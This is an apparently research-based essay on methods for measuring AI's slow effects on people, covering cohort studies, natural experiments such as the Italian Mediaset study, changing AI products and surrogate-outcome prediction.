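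Many of AI's possible effects easily cross such boundaries. Towns in one country share national laws, so if parliament allows ministries to decide tax appeals by AI, the change applies even in a town that has banned chatbots from its schools. Large employers also recruit nationally, so if one stops reading application letters, this affects applicants from every town.

Both towns also rely on the same few AI models. Parikh and colleagues call ambient exposure "non-local" because a single update to a model can change what millions of people encounter wherever they live. If a widely used model's answers begin to favour one side of a political question, journalists and officials who rely on it may pass the slant on to readers in either town who have never used it.

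Suppose that, of the 0.10 SD of harm that universal use does to everyone, 0.04 comes through classmates and neighbours and 0.06 through national employers, media and government. A trial that kept whole towns free of AI would find 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 SD. This is three times the result of a trial on individuals, but only half of the true 0.12 SD.

Adding more towns would not capture the remaining effects. Even if half the towns in the country gave up AI, national employers and ministries would respond to the country as a whole, and people in both halves would live with the result. Felton concludes that a trial could capture the effects of institutional adaptation only if a substantial part of a country's population quit AI. Researchers would then need to compare countries, which would mix in the effects of national laws and markets. They would still miss the influence of any model that both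 countries used.

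## What can be learned without random assignment?

Researchers can learn a good deal about a technology without deciding who uses it. Cohort studies exposed the dangers of smoking, but they are less reliable for effects as small as those AI may have. Natural experiments are more reliable for small effects, and economists have used one to trace the influence of commercial television on Italian elections for more than a decade. This was possible because some towns received the new channels years before others, but gaps that long are rare in access to AI.

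### A hundred-year study of families

The American Institutes for Research (AIR), a non-profit research organisation, plans to study AI's effects for a century. When AIR announced the project in March 2026, its president, Jessica Heppen, said the most profound effects would unfold over years and decades. *The AI Century Study* describes a cohort of American children growing up with AI, together with their families. Researchers would regularly survey and interview them, and would consult school, employment and health records where appropriate. AIR calls the study non-experimental because it would observe people's use of AI without trying to change it.

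The project is at an early stage and had not begun collecting data when AIR's *Neuroscientist Gaya Dowling Joins the American Institutes for Research* announced its new director in October 2026. Dowling had spent a decade running the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows nearly 12,000 young Americans and costs $500 million, or about $42,000 per participant. At the same rate, a study of that size would cost $5 billion over a century, though AIR could save money by omitting brain scans.

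A broad cohort study can answer questions nobody had in mind at the start. AIR's Project Talent began following American high school students in 1960, and researchers now use its data to study dementia. The AI Century Study might likewise help detect a harm nobody has predicted, which a trial designed around one outcome could easily miss.

However, it will start too late to show what its participants were like before chatbots, a gap that older cohorts can partly fill. ABCD's participants joined at nine or ten, between 2016 and 2018, so researchers had tested them repeatedly before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025) describes two older British cohorts, one of more than 14,000 children born in the early 1990s and one of 19,000 born in 2000 and 2001. It estimates that a new analysis of existing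 data like these would cost £400,000 to £800,000. Newer cohorts could add questions about AI cheaply. One British project, Generation New Era, plans to follow about 30,000 babies born in 2026.

Those questions should cover more than whether someone uses AI. Parikh and colleagues would record people's access to AI, which tools they use, how much and for what purpose they use them, and how much they depend on them. AI companies have detailed usage logs, but only for their own active users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these logs to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

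### Do AI friends make people lonely?

A Gallup poll shows why a single round of questions would not be enough. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness had led people to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained the pattern.

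The first possibility is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and half of the lonely ones seek out an AI friend, compared with 29% of the others. Then 30% of the teenagers with AI friends will be lonely, compared with 15% of those without. AI friends will seem to double the risk of loneliness even though they have made nobody lonelier.

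The third possibility is confounding, in which some other factor affects both AI use and loneliness. Gallup found that young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. Loneliness was also more common among those who often talked online to strangers or online-only friends. A teenager who finds it hard to make friends at school might use AI for companionship, talk often to people they know only online, and feel lonely.

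A randomised trial suggests that AI can contribute to loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after the 14-day group went back to AI. The 14-day group also spent more time socialising, and some of them asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. But 84% of the participants mainly used AI for productivity, so the trial provides little evidence about AI friends, and Gallup's pattern could still be largely reverse causation.

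Researchers can question the same people repeatedly to find out whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. This helps, but years of research on social media have not settled a very similar dispute. According to the UK government study, Britain's chief medical officers found too little evidence in 2019 to establish a causal risk, partly because unhappy children may spend more time online. In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies still could not determine social media's overall effect on young people's well-being. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, urge researchers to correct the persistent weaknesses of that work before a wave of studies on AI and children repeats them.

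### Right about smoking, wrong about hormones

In 1951 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill sent a questionnaire about smoking to doctors throughout Britain, and about 40,000 sent back usable answers. Doll and Hill then recorded how the doctors died. By 1956, lung cancer was killing about 0.07 in 1,000 non-smoking men each year and 1.66 in 1,000 heavy smokers, roughly 24 times the rate.

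The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more prone to cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how much such an explanation would require. If smoking were harmless, the gene would have to be at least 24 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers to account for Doll and Hill's figures. Even if every heavy smoker had it, no more than about 4% of non-smokers could. Nobody has found a trait that divides the two groups so sharply. Doctors who gave up smoking also lived longer than those who continued, which a gene would not easily explain.

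The study's length also mattered. After 40 years, Doll, Richard Peto and colleagues reported that results from the first 20 years had substantially underestimated the damage, because many of the deaths came after decades of smoking. After 50 years, they estimated that men who kept smoking cigarettes died about ten years younger than men who never smoked.

Cornfield's argument rules out far fewer alternative explanations when the effect is small. Suppose that heavy chatbot users are 1.2 times as likely as other people to have a severe mental breakdown. If chronic insomnia triples the risk, and 22% of heavy users have insomnia compared with 10% of everyone else, insomnia alone would explain the whole difference. A cohort study would have to measure insomnia, and every other factor like it, to show that chatbot use raised the risk.

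Hormone therapy is the standard example of how studies without random assignment can mislead. In the Nurses' Health Study, a large American cohort, women who took hormones after menopause had about 40% less heart disease than women who did not. Many doctors took this as a reason to prescribe hormones. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormones or a placebo. It stopped this trial in 2002, after following the women for an average of about five years, because the risks exceeded the benefits. The women on hormones had 29% more heart disease than those on the placebo, and more strokes and breast cancer.

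One likely reason is that women who chose hormones were generally healthier and better off than women who didn't. The American survey by Parikh and colleagues showed that AI users also differ from non-users in education, and they probably differ in many ways that are harder to measure.

### Imitating a trial with cohort data

Researchers had also erred by comparing women who were already taking hormones with women who were not. Such a comparison could easily miss a woman who had a heart attack soon after starting, whereas the trial followed every participant from her first pill.

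In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it had been a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not. The starters' rate of heart disease was 1.42 times as high in the first two years (95% interval 0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 times as high over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18), so the large apparent benefit had disappeared. Bias did not explain all of the original disagreement with the randomised trial, which had included different women, many of them well past the menopause when they started.

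Studies of AI could easily make the same mistake. If a teenager tries a companion chatbot, becomes distressed and quits, a survey that compares current users with everyone else will count that teenager as a non-user.

Epidemiologists call Hernán's approach target trial emulation. Researchers first write down the trial they would run if they could, then look in a cohort for people whose behaviour matches each part of it. Parikh and colleagues outline a cohort study of chatbots and teenage depression that fits this approach well:

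| Part of the trial | What researchers would use in the cohort |
|---|---|
| Participants | People aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression |
| Treatment | Chatbot use over 12 months, from self-reports and app logs |
| Outcome | A score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire for adolescents, or a clinical diagnosis |
| Differences to adjust for | Earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships |

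Friendships are hard to adjust for because they can be both a cause and a result of chatbot use. A girl who loses some friends in March may turn to a chatbot in April, then lose another friend in May because of the hours she spends with it. If researchers ignore friendships, they may blame the chatbot for the effects of losing friends in March. But if they compare teenagers who have the same number of friends in May, they will miss part of the harm the chatbot did.

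Weighting can help when heavy chatbot users already differ from other people. Suppose that 80 of 100 teenagers with few friends use chatbots heavily, compared with 20 of 100 with many friends. Suppose also that 20% of those with few friends and 5% of those with many become depressed, whatever their chatbot use. The depression rate will be 17% among heavy users and 8% among the rest. Researchers can remove this gap by weighting each teenager by 1/p, where p is the probability that someone with as many friends would have the same level of chatbot use. A heavy user with few friends then counts as 1.25 people (1/0.8), and a lighter user with few friends counts as five (1/0.2). Each group now represents 100 teenagers with few friends and 100 with many, and both have a depression rate of 12.5%. Researchers can recalculate the weights every month from the friendships each person had before that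 month, so they never adjust for damage that the chatbot does later.

The method can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. A teenager may feel low for months before a doctor diagnoses depression, and may start talking to a chatbot during that time. The method also needs people who don't use chatbots. If only 5% of teenagers with few friends avoided them, each of those teenagers would count as 20 people, and a few unusual cases could decide the result. Parikh and colleagues add that the chatbot itself may change during the year, and that its effects are hard to separate from those of the activities it replaces. A teenager who talks to a chatbot until two in the morning might be depressed from lack of sleep.

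### Growing older or growing up with AI

Even with a perfect record of everyone's AI use, cohort researchers could not vary age, year of birth or the current year while holding the other two constant, because a person's age always equals the current year minus their year of birth.

Suppose that people's scores on a reasoning test change by *a* points for each year they age, by *p* points for each calendar year because of events that affect everyone alive, and by *c* points for each later year of birth. Researchers who follow the same people will observe *a* + *p*. Researchers who compare this year's 40-year-olds with last year's will observe *p* + *c*. If the first figure is −0.5 and the second is −0.3, at least two explanations fit:

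| Yearly change in score due to | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing (*a*) | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Events that affect everyone (*p*) | −0.3 | 0 |
| Later year of birth (*c*) | 0 | −0.3 |

In explanation A, something such as AI is weakening the reasoning of people of all ages. In explanation B, it has no effect on adults, but each generation grows up reasoning less well than the last. A government would respond quite differently to each. Testing people of different ages in the same year can't distinguish the two explanations, because this gives *a* − *c*, which is −0.2 in both cases.

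A sudden change is easier to interpret. If scores at every age had been steady and then dropped in 2023, neither ageing nor year of birth could explain the drop. But a slow harm is mostly a steady trend, and researchers can't divide a steady trend among the effects of age, year of birth and calendar year without further assumptions.

A cohort of people who are all about the same age is even worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *K-12 Schooling and Cognition Content Panel*, a planning document for a new American cohort, warns that such a study cannot distinguish the effects of ageing from those of a recession, a pandemic or a war. AIR's plan to include whole families would at least add people of different ages. It might also let researchers compare siblings who first used AI at different ages, which would rule out many differences between families as explanations.

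### Italian towns behind hills

In a good natural experiment, people do not choose when a technology reaches them. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) studies the spread of Mediaset, the commercial television network owned by Silvio Berlusconi, later Italy's prime minister.

Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed only local stations. Berlusconi got round this limit in 1980 by having formally independent stations broadcast the same programmes at the same time, and he bought two rival networks over the next few years. A good signal from his company, Mediaset, reached about half of Italians in 1985, 87% in 1987 and 98% by the end of 1990.

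The new channels spent 63% of their airtime on light entertainment and 27% on films, with almost no educational programmes and no news until 1991. RAI, the state broadcaster, spent 34% on news and 22% on education.

Berlusconi launched his party, Forza Italia, only three months before the 1994 election, so he is unlikely to have chosen which towns to reach in the early 1980s with that election in mind. He had also taken over most of his transmitters from local stations. But the towns with a strong signal in 1985 were larger and richer than the others, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading.

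Durante and colleagues used hills to make a fairer one. Imagine two towns equally far from the same transmitter, one with a clear view of it and the other behind a ridge. Mediaset had given the researchers the position, height and power of all 1,710 transmitters it operated in 1985. With engineering software, they calculated the signal each town received and the signal it would have received if Italy were flat. They then estimated:

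vote share = β × actual signal + γ × flat-country signal + local characteristics + error

The second term accounts for a town's distance from powerful transmitters, so β depends on chance differences in terrain. Mountain towns may also vote differently for other reasons, so the researchers adjusted for altitude, ruggedness, income and education. They compared only towns in the same electoral district and local job market.

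In the simplest comparison, a signal one standard deviation stronger went with 2.9 percentage points more of the vote for Forza Italia in 1994. After the adjustments, the difference was 0.85 points, so about 70% of the original gap had come from other differences between the towns. The remaining difference lasted for five elections:

| Election | Extra votes for Forza Italia (percentage points) | 95% interval |
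|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.85 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| 1996 | 0.71 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| 2001 | 0.83 | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| 2006 | 0.95 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| 2008 | 1.02 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| 2013 | 0.20 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

This result is striking because the towns Mediaset reached early had only about three more years of it than the others. The researchers estimate that without any entertainment television in the 1980s, Forza Italia would have lost about 1.5 percentage points in 1994, and Berlusconi's coalition would have lost 18 of 463 contested seats. This assumes that each extra year had the same effect.

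In election surveys, people who had been under ten in 1985 were about 8 percentage points more likely to vote for Forza Italia if their town had a stronger signal, and people who had been 55 or older were about 10 points more likely. The effect on people of other ages was not significant. The older group had got into the habit of watching Mediaset, and many later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi.

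The researchers suspected an effect on the children's thinking skills. In a 2012 international test of adults, those who had been under ten in 1985 scored 17 points lower in numeracy (about a quarter of a standard deviation of the scores) and 13 points lower in literacy (about a fifth) for each standard deviation increase in signal strength. Those who had a stronger signal as children were also less interested in politics and less likely to belong to voluntary associations. Durante and colleagues suggest that entertainment had taken time away from reading, studying and play, and that Berlusconi's simple language appealed more to the adults these children became.

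### How far to believe the television study

The study assumes that hills affected later votes only through the television signal. Nobody can fully test this, but the available checks are encouraging. After the adjustments, the signal in 1985 was unrelated to how towns had voted between 1976 and 1992. The result was almost the same in towns with fewer than 10,000 people, which were too small for anyone to have targeted. It was also similar in comparisons between pairs of neighbouring towns on either side of the limit of good reception.

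Many of the transmitters had carried local commercial stations before Berlusconi took them over, so those earlier stations may also have caused part of the effect.

The evidence on thinking skills is much weaker than the evidence on votes. The intervals are wide, from −32 to −2 points for numeracy and from −27 to +2 for literacy, so the literacy result could be due to chance. The researchers also matched people to the signal in the town where they lived when they took the test, although some had grown up elsewhere. Random moves would have made the effect look smaller, but if able young people were especially likely to leave towns with good reception, the harm would have looked larger.

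Military records provide a larger test. The researchers obtained the scores of 1.36 million Italian men, born between 1973 and 1978, on an intelligence test that the army gave them at about 18 and scored from 1 to 7. A stronger signal in childhood was associated with scores only 0.02 to 0.05 points lower. If the scores had a standard deviation of about one point, that is 0.02 to 0.05 SD, around a tenth to a fifth of the loss in numeracy. The two tests measure different things, but the military estimate deserves more weight because effects detected in small samples tend to be exaggerated. Men who had a strong signal were also 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more likely to get one of the bottom two scores, compared with an overall rate of 2.4%, so the harm may have fallen mainly on boys who were already struggling.

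Durante and colleagues also cite research by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that the arrival of television in the United States slightly raised children's test scores. The programs people watched may have mattered more than whether they had a television, much as tutors that give hints seem safer than chatbots that give answers.

The Italian study compared whole towns, so it included effects that passed between neighbours, which a trial on individuals would miss. It could not measure changes that Mediaset brought to the whole country, such as politicians everywhere learning to campaign like entertainers.

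### Where AI arrives unevenly

Italy also provided an early natural experiment with AI when ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks in April 2023, following an order from the data protection regulator. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy began using tools to bypass internet blocks. The ban was too brief and too easy to evade to reveal a harm that takes years to develop.

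Some national blocks last longer, but they usually stop particular companies rather than AI itself. American chatbots are officially unavailable in China, for instance, but people there use Chinese ones. Countries also differ in how much their people choose to use AI. Gault reports that almost 40% of young Brazilians use it daily, compared with 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain. But Brazil differs from those countries in many other ways, so this is closer to a cohort comparison than a natural experiment.

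School programmes create gaps of a year or more in pupils' access to AI through school. Estonia's AI Leap began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades, and left out those in their final year. Researchers could compare the final exam results of the last pupils to miss the programme with those of the next year's pupils. Estonia already records these results. But both groups could use chatbots at home, and home use was probably rising from one year to the next, so researchers would also need to follow exam results in neighbouring countries. Even then, the evidence would cover only one country's programme.

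The United States may provide more cases. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), an American think tank, reported in September that some of the country's largest school districts were adopting pauses on AI in schools. American states test most pupils in reading and mathematics every year from about age eight to fourteen, so researchers will have scores from before and after each pause. But districts choose whether to pause, and researchers will have to account for that. The policies are popular with parents, and a district with worried parents may also restrict phones or hire more teachers. A pause may last only a year or two, and pupils can still use chatbots on their phones. Researchers could therefore learn how bringing AI into lessons affects pupils, but not how growing up with AI does.

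Age limits treat nearly identical people differently, but only briefly. If a country banned chatbots for under-16s, as Australia has done with social media accounts, a girl just under 16 would gain access only weeks after a girl who had just turned 16. The gap in access would be larger between children who were different ages when the ban began, since a 15-year-old would lose one year of access and a ten-year-old would lose six. But those children were born five years apart, so differences between generations would confound the comparison.

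A limit based on date of birth would work much better for research. British governments have proposed a lifetime ban on selling tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards. A similar rule for one kind of AI product would give people born days apart different legal access to it for decades, although the younger ones could borrow an older friend's account. No government is likely to adopt such a rule to help researchers, and a lifetime ban on a useful product would be hard to justify.

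Language differences may provide the longest gaps in access to good AI. AI models generally work less well in languages with little written material online, and speakers of some of those languages may wait years for a chatbot as good as the English one. These speakers often live in poorer places with fewer schools, so comparing them with English speakers would reveal little about AI's effects. Researchers could instead look for a sudden improvement in how well AI works in one language, and compare its speakers with neighbours who speak another, before and after the change. This requires regular test scores recorded by language, which many of the poorest countries do not have.

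Parikh and colleagues also suggest watching for changes by AI companies, such as new safety filters. In November 2025, for example, the companion service Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A cohort study that was already asking teenagers about their mood and chatbot use could compare its Character.AI users with users of services that had not changed. Without such a study, researchers would have to ask people to remember how they had felt before the change.

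Several of these gaps may be long enough to study if somebody records them, though none is as clean as the Italian one. Durante and colleagues could reconstruct which towns received Mediaset in 1985 because the company still had a technical report on every transmitter. The equivalent for AI would be a dated list of which schools and offices allowed which tools, and which version of a model each tool used. A school district that changes its policy twice in a year may have no record of those changes by 2045.

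## Would the result still apply when it arrived, and could it come sooner?

A twenty-year study that begins in 2027 will produce its results in 2047, mostly about AI products that have disappeared. What it finds about people could still apply, even though its findings about those products may be of little use. Researchers could get an answer sooner by predicting late outcomes from early ones, but AI may change the relationships these predictions depend on.

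### The treatment keeps changing

A drug trial can give patients the same compound for ten years, but AI companies keep replacing their models. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, examined the dates of 741 registered AI trials. Their planned length averaged 11.3 months, long enough to span more than three generations of models. At that pace, a twenty-year study would span more than 60 generations.

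METR's experiments give a rough idea of how much the models are improving, which counting releases doesn't show. AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, but METR believes it was speeding them up by early 2026.

A product can also change while keeping its name. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of how AI affects people's performance. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer use the earlier version. This person said that anyone who ran a three-month study without noticing such an update would be "comparing apples and oranges".

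How much an update matters depends on who receives it. If everyone in the AI group gets it on the same day, the trial is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some of them get it, pupils with the same recorded treatment are using different products. Paskov and colleagues describe nine challenges, and they consider updates the only one specific to AI systems, with little or no precedent in other trials.

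Some products disappear or change hands. The companion service Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not be transferred. Researchers hoping to compare teenagers' conversations with their later lives would have needed their own copies of those conversations.

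The comparison group's ordinary tools change too. Suppose an AI tutor lowers pupils' scores on a reasoning test by 5 points, compared with using no AI, in both 2027 and 2037. If the search engines that other pupils use have no AI in 2027, but by 2037 include AI that lowers scores by 4 points, the measured loss from the tutor will fall from 5 points to 1, even though the tutor is just as harmful. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also found results hard to compare over time because people become better at using AI. One described a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide a large overall change.

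Most of the interviewees worked in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company. Their studies had a median of 110 participants and measured what people could do with AI rather than slow harm. But if products and comparison groups change noticeably during such studies, they will change far more over decades.

### How fast does a finding go out of date?

*Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) discusses temporal validity, the degree to which a finding from one period still holds in a later one. Researchers who apply a result to another town can adjust for differences in age or income if the original study included people of similar ages and incomes, but they cannot adjust for something that did not exist when the study took place. Munger's example is censorship, which used to help governments control the news. Studies from before smartphones, however large, could not show how well censorship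 would work once most people carried a camera and an internet connection.

Even a short experiment can be out of date by the time it is published. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* describes a trial that replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. In the summer of 2021, Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed to compete with TikTok. When the researchers published their results in 2023, the study was, in Munger's words, "already historical".

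A simple model shows how much the speed of change matters. Suppose a finding loses half its relevance over some fixed period, its half-life:

remaining weight = 0.5^(years passed / half-life)

| Half-life | Weight after 3 years | Weight after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% | 0.1% |
| 5 years | 66% | 6% |
| 10 years | 81% | 25% |

If we treat a result's weight like sample size, and that weight halves every ten years, a twenty-year-old result from 12,600 people would count as much as a new result from 3,150. If the weight halves every two years, the old result would count as much as a new one from about 12 people.

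Nobody knows the right half-life for findings about AI, and their relevance may not fade steadily. A finding might hold for eight years and then become useless when a new kind of product appears. CGD's note gives the example of a trial designed before AI models could speak, which would reveal little about children who are too young to type but can talk to a chatbot.

How dated a finding is also depends on when the relevant exposure happened. In a twenty-year study of how AI affects adults' work, the products they used last year may matter most. But if the study measures how learning to read with AI affects people at 25, the relevant products will be two decades old, even if the researchers tested the participants recently.

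### What may outlast the models

In *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to a later version of Munger's argument, Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) argue that causal knowledge can be useful even when a particular estimate no longer applies. They give the example of germ theory, which gives doctors a good idea of where to look, even though it does not predict how dangerous a new illness will be and some diseases do not involve microorganisms.

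The loss of unpractised skills could be a similarly durable finding. Researchers could divide the harm from an AI tool into two parts:

loss of skill = hours of practice replaced × loss per hour

The first part changes with every product, but the second depends mainly on how people learn and forget. Suppose that giving up one hour of writing practice a week lowers a pupil's writing ability by 0.03 SD over a school year. If a tool in 2027 replaces one hour a week and a tool in 2047 replaces three, the losses would be 0.03 and 0.09 SD, assuming each hour matters equally. A study could therefore help predict the effects of future products if it recorded hours of practice rather than only whether pupils had AI.

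The Turkish maths trial offers some support for this approach. Only the chatbot that gave answers did harm, so how much of the work pupils did themselves seems to have mattered more than whether they used AI. The same could be true of tutors built on much newer models. But the trial covered only a few lessons, so it does not show how quickly people lose a skill over many years.

The fifty-year study of British doctors who smoked is an encouraging precedent. Manufacturers added filters and reduced tar during the study, but smokers still inhaled smoke and the main finding held. AI products may have less in common with one another than cigarettes do. One chatbot may write a pupil's essay while another refuses to, so "AI use" may be too broad a category to have one lasting effect.

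People also learn and change their behaviour. Jang and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that economic models could therefore work in the short run and fail later. If a trial shows that pupils learn less when a chatbot writes their essays, schools may have them write in class instead. A later trial might then find no harm, partly because teachers had acted on the earlier one.

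### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use to predict a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for instance, may use tumour size to predict survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction.

To apply their method to AI, researchers would first need older data on people whose early and late outcomes they already know. They might use a cohort that took tests at 12 and again at 30, long before chatbots existed. Suppose the older data show this relationship, with every score in standard deviations:

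predicted reasoning at 30 = 0.4 × reasoning at 12 + 0.2 × persistence at 12

The researchers would then run a new trial of an AI tutor and measure its effects at 12. If the tutor lowered reasoning by 0.10 SD and persistence by 0.20 SD, they would put those effects into the formula:

0.4 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × (−0.20) = −0.08 SD

They would have an estimate of the loss at 30 some 18 years early. The method relies on three assumptions:

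- **Unconfoundedness:** in the new trial, the pupils with the tutor and those without it are comparable. A lottery takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy:** the tutor affects reasoning at 30 only through the early outcomes in the formula. For two pupils with the same background and the same scores at 12, knowing which one had the tutor would not improve the prediction.
- **Comparability:** the early scores predict reasoning at 30 in the same way for the new pupils as for the older cohort.

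Researchers cannot test the second and third assumptions with the early results and older data alone. They have to wait for at least some of the later outcomes.

### A test on nine years of job training

Athey and colleagues tested their method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. A trial in Riverside County in the late 1980s had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

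The researchers then acted as though they had only the early results from Riverside. They used data on 13,725 people in three other places, Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over nine years. The table compares their predictions with the average difference in employment up to that point, in percentage points:

| Quarters of early data | Average difference so far | Surrogate index |
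|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, an earlier nine-year analysis, found that the programme's advantage tended to shrink. Assuming after six quarters that the early difference would last would have produced an estimate nearly twice the true effect. The surrogate index came close to the true effect seven and a half years early.

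But with only one quarter's data, the index would have missed most of the effect. The researchers knew six quarters were enough because they also had the nine-year results. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have worked in several trials, so later researchers know which early measurements to use.

The test was also easier than a study of AI would be. The nine-year average that the researchers were predicting included people's employment in the first six quarters, and all four places were in California and were studied over the same period. The test therefore does not show whether a relationship from one era would hold in another.

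The method has performed less well in development economics. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared surrogate predictions with the measured results of nine long trials and found that the predictions were too low on average. If this happened because the early measurements missed some of the ways the programmes worked, surrogates could underestimate a harm from AI for the same reason.

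### How AI could break the link

The Turkish trial shows how badly a surrogate can fail. Before chatbots, pupils who scored well on practice problems had usually learned the material, so practice scores were a reasonable guide to exam results. But the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores and lowered exam scores, a reversal statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Anyone predicting exam results from practice scores would have expected a gain instead of a loss.

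Testing pupils without AI would avoid that mistake, but the link between early test scores and adult life could still change. In the example above, the tutor's predicted effect at 30 was a loss of 0.08 SD. If adults leave most reasoning to AI and lose much of their early advantage through lack of practice, early scores might matter half as much, and the loss would be 0.04 SD. If strong reasoners at 12 later learn far more from AI than weaker ones, early scores might matter twice as much, and the loss would be 0.16 SD. We can't tell which is closer from data on people who grew up before chatbots.

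Medicine shows the risk of relying on surrogate outcomes. IFP, an American think tank, describes one that has little validity in breast cancer. Regulators still relied on it to approve drugs such as bevacizumab for the disease, and withdrew the approvals after further studies found no effect on survival.

A formula from older data would also miss harm from continued AI use, because it would treat the first year's loss as a single setback and predict only how much of it lasts. In the earlier example, a pupil loses 0.02 SD every six months and never recovers, so the gap is 0.04 SD after one year and 0.40 SD after ten. The formula would leave out the 0.36 SD lost over the last nine years.

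Averages can also mislead, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains with the example of customers who might cancel a subscription. In schools, an AI tutor might raise the scores of 80% of pupils by 0.10 SD and lower those of the other 20% by the same amount. The average would rise by 0.06 SD, but if most of the pupils at risk of dropping out were in the second group, more pupils might drop out.

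Technology companies' extensive experience with surrogates is partly reassuring. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought effects seldom change direction between the short run and the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same decision 95% of the time.

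But the exceptions matter for slow harms. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts also warned that a surrogate works best for experiments similar to those it came from and can go out of date. Its margin of error may also be too narrow, because it doesn't account for hidden biases.

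These companies mostly want to predict whether people will keep using a product, which is a poor measure of whether the product is good for them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* observes that makers of recommendation systems moved from clicks to longer-term measures such as retention, but that these measures can still miss problems such as addiction, or even make them worse.

Companies can also correct their mistakes fairly quickly. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that running more and faster tests makes up for some loss of reliability. This makes sense for a streaming service that can remove an unpopular feature next month, but a wrong prediction about children's reasoning might go unnoticed for twenty years.

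A surrogate may also stop working once people have a reason to manipulate it. One of Sigerson and colleagues' experts gave the example of a company that knows activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. The company could send everyone a notification on day 7, which would raise activity that day without making anyone more likely to stay. Similarly, if regulators approved AI tutors based on a six-month test, companies could train pupils for that test. Using several different tests would make this harder.

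A surrogate index is therefore more useful for warning of harm than for ruling it out. A prediction that pupils will do worse on tests taken without AI is a good reason to investigate further, but a prediction of no loss is weak evidence of safety while they keep using AI.

### A new group every year

Munger recommends frequent studies of a representative and regularly updated group when both the population and the effect are changing. An AI study could follow this advice by repeating the earlier lottery, between starting AI at 11 and starting at 14, with a new set of 11-year-olds each year. Results for three of the yearly groups would arrive as follows:

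| Year of enrolment | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| 2032 | 2033 | 2035 | 2042 |
| 2037 | 2038 | 2040 | 2047 |

Researchers would always have a recent estimate of the effect of a year's use. If the loss after one year fell from 0.10 SD in the 2027 group to 0.02 SD in the 2032 group, the 2027 group's ten-year result, due in 2037, would probably overstate the danger to newer pupils.

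The older groups would also improve the predictions for the younger ones. By 2037 researchers would know how the first group's early losses had developed over ten years of life with AI, which is a much better basis for a surrogate index than data from the 1990s. They could also check the predictions they made in 2028. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments, but that even a few are valuable.

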